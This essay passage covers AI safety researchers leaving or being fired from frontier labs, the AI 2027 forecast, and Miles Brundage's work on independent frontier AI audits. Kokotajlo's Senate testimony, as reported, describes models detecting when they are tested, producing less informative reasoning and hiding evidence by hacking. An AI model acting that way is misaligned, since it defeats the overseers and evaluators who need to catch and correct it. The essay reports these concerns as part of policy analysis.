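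With a first doubling of five months, the task length becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever it was at the start. Critics objected that this assumption largely determines the forecast, so current measurements of AI ability influence it less than readers might expect. The objection is serious for the model's dates, but it matters less for the scenario's account of how automated research could get out of control, which doesn't depend on a particular year.

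The title of AI 2027 also caused confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years or never, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. It was reasonable to set the story in the most likely year, but someone who saw only the title would naturally think the authors were predicting that AGI would probably exist by the end of 2027.

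In September 2026, Kokotajlo forecast about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. This forecast is about the research process, so it isn't directly comparable with a date for AGI.

### Attention and policy

*AI 2027* quickly reached people in government. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and 16 months later Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee that three trends would make misbehaving AI harder to catch: models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence.

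Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency. He compared the limits OpenAI had put on METR's investigation to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to look into a worker's death and forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also recommended moving computing power away from automating AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of theirs for AI research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

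Cutting the share from 50% to 10% would be a fivefold reduction, but a limit set as a share allows more computing power as companies grow. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, 10% of it would match the amount used for research today in about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's test for whether the companies had slowed was whether progress towards automated research actually slowed, which would reveal this problem.

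By early December 2026 Congress had enacted neither recommendation. Altman had promised independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to OpenAI on September 12, after METR published its investigation but before Kokotajlo testified. The clearest change Kokotajlo helped bring about was the end of OpenAI's threat to vested equity, which resulted from his refusal to sign and the reporting around it, a year before *AI 2027* was published.

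The project has also become more explicit about what it wants governments to do. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out policies for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. By the time Kokotajlo discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast, he had revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

Forecasting can also help outsiders judge companies' voluntary measures. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly a twentieth of the delay. Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The estimate depends on the project's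 model, but it gives outsiders a reason not to assume that delaying training by six weeks postpones the risks by as much.

### The case against leaving

One objection to resigning over safety concerns is that the company makes its next decision without the people who were worried. Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI strengthens this objection. He warned Goldman about groupthink, because what counts as a reasonable view inside a lab depends on what most people there think and on their incentives. Each cautious person who leaves makes the cautious view a little less common, and those who remain may find it harder to defend.

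Researchers who leave usually reply that they had little influence to lose. Kokotajlo thought OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who focused on AGI safety, and he no longer trusted its leaders to change course. He believed he had learned useful things there and had probably done some good, but he regretted not leaving before the board crisis. Others expect to get more done elsewhere, as O'Keefe presumably did. Both can be good reasons for a particular person to go, but the company may still be worse off afterwards, and someone who has just lost several internal arguments may underestimate what they could still achieve by staying.

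Insiders sometimes influence their employers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, and that by the end of September 2026 Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Kokotajlo told the Senate that they had not yet meaningfully done so. Having left OpenAI, he can't observe work there himself, so he relied on people still inside for part of his evidence. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI capabilities researcher, who had admitted to barely looking at raw code any more.

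Before leaving Google DeepMind in 2026, Alex Turner tried to change a specific decision about military use from the inside. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, and Turner feared that Google would agree to terms permitting autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 colleagues signed. Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over the use of force, banned untargeted profiling and created a seven-person review body. By Turner's account, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, asked for policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but no evaluation came back.

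In April Google reportedly signed a classified agreement allowing "any lawful government purpose". It included language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but did not let Google veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Turner resigned, turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and had no new job at first.

The campaign had some effect before it failed. Dean and other Google employees signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon, and press reports said this made some officials warier of relying on Google. But Turner's experience mostly supports the case for leaving, since an unusually determined insider won no binding terms. It also suggests that resigning puts little pressure on a company once it has made its decision. Turner had thought Google could ignore 100 research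 engineers walking out, but not a credible threat from one or two people it couldn't replace. As far as Turner knew, only one other person left over the deal.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Some safety researchers leave because they are dismissed. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, wrote that they were accused of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation.

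OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information and broke company policy (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but published no specifics.

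The three gave their version on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board committee that Christiano had joined a month earlier. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three argue that OpenAI was writing its rules for such work as it went along, and that Korbak did everything possible to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

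The accounts conflict most directly over METR. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The letter is more detailed than anything OpenAI has published, but it comes from people defending their own conduct. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't release, so outsiders can't settle the matter from public information.

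In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. By Aschenbrenner's account, summarised in *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and had refused to sign a staff letter calling for the board to resign.

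The 2026 dismissals complicate the advice to stay inside the labs. METR's investigators needed someone at OpenAI who understood the systems and was willing to talk, so external evaluation would be harder if many people like Korbak left. But if employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, those who stay will also be less useful to evaluators. SB 53 probably offers little help, because it doesn't protect disclosures to METR. The letter asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to give evaluators access. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said it had not abandoned that commitment.

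Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misalignment in AI systems. Two of the three had therefore left outside organizations for OpenAI before it dismissed them.

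## Miles Brundage and independent policy research

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 on much better terms than Kokotajlo had. Sam Altman commented on a draft of his farewell post, and the company offered to support whatever he did next. Brundage gave up what he called essentially his dream job because he thought he could do more for AI policy from outside the industry.

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI. He started as a research scientist on the policy team, became head of policy research, and was finally Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, advising executives and the board on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he credits his teams with starting the company's external red teaming programme, in which outside experts try to make a model misbehave. They also led the work on its first several system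 cards, which describe a model's risks and how the developer tested for them. Both let outsiders see more than before, though OpenAI still picked the experts and wrote the cards.

### Brundage's reasons

Brundage's first reason for leaving was that he lacked the time for research he thought important and the freedom to publish it. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output, that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described the limits as increasingly restrictive. Brundage put it more mildly. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but "for me the constraints have become too much". Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic lets him publish most personal writing without approval, which suggests that such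 restrictions depend a lot on the employer and the job.

Brundage also wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased. He found it difficult to be impartial about colleagues he worked with every day, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. Warnings that AI is improving quickly, for example, are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry. Leaving helps with that perception almost immediately, although Brundage expected some people to still think he was too sympathetic to industry. It probably does less to reduce the bias itself, since friendships and habits of thought outlast a job.

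Finally, he said he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told OpenAI's executives and board a fair amount about what the company needed to fix, and he thought he could do more about the world's readiness from outside it.

Not everyone accepted this last explanation. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quoted a commenter who doubted that Brundage had run out of things to say and concluded that OpenAI's leaders weren't listening. It also raised the possibility that the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit had affected the timing. Meyer suggested that Brundage may have left because his job had shrunk as OpenAI hired more senior policy staff. All of this is guesswork, and Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's requests for comment. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, so OpenAI hadn't closed all the gaps he had pointed out. But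 he added that its leaders would mostly agree, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when it matters.

Brundage still advised many people, perhaps most, to work at OpenAI if they could. Regulation determined little of what frontier labs did, so a lot depended on their employees, and he thought safety and security jobs there were especially valuable. He wrote that policy research belongs outside the company more often than safety and security work does, although OpenAI needed some people to argue internally for good policy. This distinction makes sense because safety researchers often need the company's models, while policy researchers may need to recommend laws that the company would dislike.

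*End of an Era* raised the possibility that Brundage had held back criticism to avoid scaring safety-minded people away from OpenAI. If so, his advice to join could still be sincere, but his account of the company would be more favorable than his real opinion.

### The AGI Readiness team

OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team as he left. It had already broken up one other team concerned with advanced AI that year, Superalignment. The economic researchers on Brundage's team went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. Some of the team's projects moved to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam.

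The work officially continued, but some of it seems to have no longer had a clear place at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, left before the end of the year. She had joined in 2021 to help set up safety policies for outside developers' use of OpenAI's models, and had since worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of digital sentience. She told colleagues in a farewell message that with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she couldn't see a place for herself to continue this kind of work there. Changes at the company over the previous year had also unsettled her.

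OpenAI may therefore have lost more than one policy researcher when Brundage resigned. Someone deciding whether to leave usually compares what they could do in each place, but a manager also has to consider what will happen to the team. It's unclear how much difference it would have made if Brundage had stayed. OpenAI may have planned to move the economists anyway, and Meyer thought losing them might have been what finally made Brundage leave.

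### AVERI and the frontier AI audit

In 2025 Brundage cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit that aims to make independent auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It launched publicly on January 15, 2026, with seven staff, including Brundage as executive director. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits itself. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies and start-ups to do that, while AVERI studies how audits should work and runs pilots. He is also a fellow at the think tank IFP and advises Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage* page.

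Its main publication is a long paper from the same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026). The paper defines an audit as rigorous third-party work that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

An independent audit goes well beyond a company's own testing. Suppose a lab tests whether a new model can help with cyberattacks and reports that the risk is low. A reader of the system card can't tell exactly how the lab ran the test, whether the result would hold under other conditions, or whether the lab softened or left out bad findings. The lab also wants to release the model on time, which can pressure its safety staff to narrow the test or approve the model too soon. An auditor would have access to internal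 records, interview staff and choose its own measures. The lab could correct factual errors in the auditor's report but not decide its conclusions.

The audit would also cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release, for instance if someone steals it or it misbehaves while staff are using it. Besides the models, the paper includes computing hardware, information security and how executives make safety decisions. It covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

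Since audits can vary in depth, the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Some outside testing with limited access | The best of existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a look at company-wide risks | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
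| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Kahn calls level 4 "treaty grade", meaning that countries could rely on it in an international agreement. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2026 arguably went somewhat beyond level 1, although both companies kept control over redactions.

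Even a good audit would soon be out of date, because companies keep changing their models and software. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when one of them stops being true. If an auditor had approved a system assuming that its agents couldn't reach the internet, the approval would lapse once they were given access.

Auditors also face the problem Cotra raised, that there are no settled methods for measuring misalignment. They can already check whether a company followed its own procedures, but that falls far short of showing that its models are safe. The paper acknowledges that audits need meaningful standards and could become a box-ticking exercise. AVERI is working on parts of the problem. Its researcher Sean McGregor released BenchRisk, a tool for judging the quality of AI benchmarks, which could let an auditor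 vouch for a lab's private tests without revealing them. Some AVERI staff also helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluation organisations. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls this an early "bronze standard".

Auditors are also hard to find, and the talent drain makes this worse. Few people have both the technical and the governance skills, and Kahn notes that those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Brundage proposes combining people from audit firms, cybersecurity, safety nonprofits and universities. The paper also recommends a cooling-off period for anyone moving between industry and auditing, in either direction. The rule is meant to protect independence, and it would make it harder for labs to hire away their auditors. But it would also delay people like Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, and so could slow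 the flow of expertise that outside evaluators depend on from the labs.

### Audits in Illinois and Washington

Governments have moved towards audits since AVERI launched. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the annual audits begin in 2028.

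These audits will be narrower than the ones AVERI proposes. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they comply with it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes clear that companies are held to their own standards, so one with a weak framework could pass by following it. AVERI's auditors would also check companies against regulations and industry best practice.

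OpenAI and Anthropic testified in support of SB 315, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed the bill, arguing that companies could not meet the audit requirement on the proposed timeline (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony*). Brundage supports audits but worries that unrealistic deadlines will lead auditors to produce many poor ones.

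The federal deadline is much tighter. Six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. The White House announced the date on December 3, giving them four weeks. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its pledge by signing a contract on December 31.

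There is little evidence that Brundage contributed to any of this. Zeff (2026), in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed SB 315. Wisor expected labs to be able to use the big accounting firms and thought they might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including METR and AVERI. His comments make AVERI a possible auditor, a role it isn't seeking, but they don't show where the law came from. The Reuters report on the accord, published by The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, mentions neither Brundage nor AVERI.

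The idea is also older than AVERI. New York included a similar requirement in its RAISE Act but dropped it during negotiations, before the governor signed the act in December 2025. Brundage had proposed third-party auditing in a paper he co-wrote in 2020, while he was at OpenAI. He didn't need to leave OpenAI to suggest audits, but leaving let him work on them full-time and argue for them without being employed by an AI company.

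### What leaving costs in knowledge

In 2024 Brundage expected that leaving would cut him off from some information about the most advanced AI. He thought plenty of public information still showed that policymakers should hurry, and he wrote that the gap between the labs' internal capabilities and those available to the public wasn't large. If he was right, policy researchers lost fairly little information by working outside the labs.

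That is no longer right. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). By August it had described an internal "Model 2" that appeared to be stronger still and that it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). In November, Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but some of the evidence is public, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced by an unreleased version of Claude.

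A policy researcher who left a lab in late 2026 would lose access to much more information than Brundage did, though none of this shows that he was wrong in 2024. The loss matters less for his original purpose, since public results like the Riemann proof are enough to argue that AI is advancing quickly, but it matters a great deal for judging whether a particular lab is behaving safely. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and outsiders who can use only public products cannot check the internal ones.

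Brundage's later work takes account of this. He now wants auditors to have the access he gave up when he left his job. The auditing paper predicts that non-public information will become more important, partly because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally.

### Who pays for independence

When Brundage left, OpenAI offered him funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review his work before publication. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or make people doubt it. AVERI, the auditing institute he later launched, accepts credits from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered them. Credits are still worth money, and a company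 can stop providing them, but without them a small nonprofit would have to test models with cash it needs for salaries.

At launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff and all other costs for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. If it had spent at the planned rate from the start, the money in hand would have lasted about 14 months, so it has to pay attention to what donors want.

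AVERI publishes a list of its main funders and says none of them provides a majority of its money. They include Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith used to work. Several current and former lab employees below executive level have also donated. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is probably true of people who choose to give to an auditing nonprofit, but some of them may also own shares in the labs.

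The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that gave money to AVERI, has a more obvious interest. It writes standards for AI, and Brundage said it values audits for checking that companies comply with them. Two of its staff are among the paper's many co-authors, as is an employee of UL Solutions, a product-testing company that could plausibly sell audits. Brundage argues that insurers could push AI companies into accepting audits, so on this point his recommendation matches his donor's commercial interest. There is no sign that the donation changed his view. AVERI also favours a public check on the industry, a body with government-approved standards that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

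Even so, this conflict of interest is weaker than the one he had at OpenAI, where a single company paid his salary and reviewed his publications. AVERI's donors want different things, and most of them are publicly known.

The auditors themselves may be in a worse position. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy, and they call for urgent work on alternatives. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that SB 315 requires developers to retain their own auditors. The six companies in the White House accord will also hire their own.
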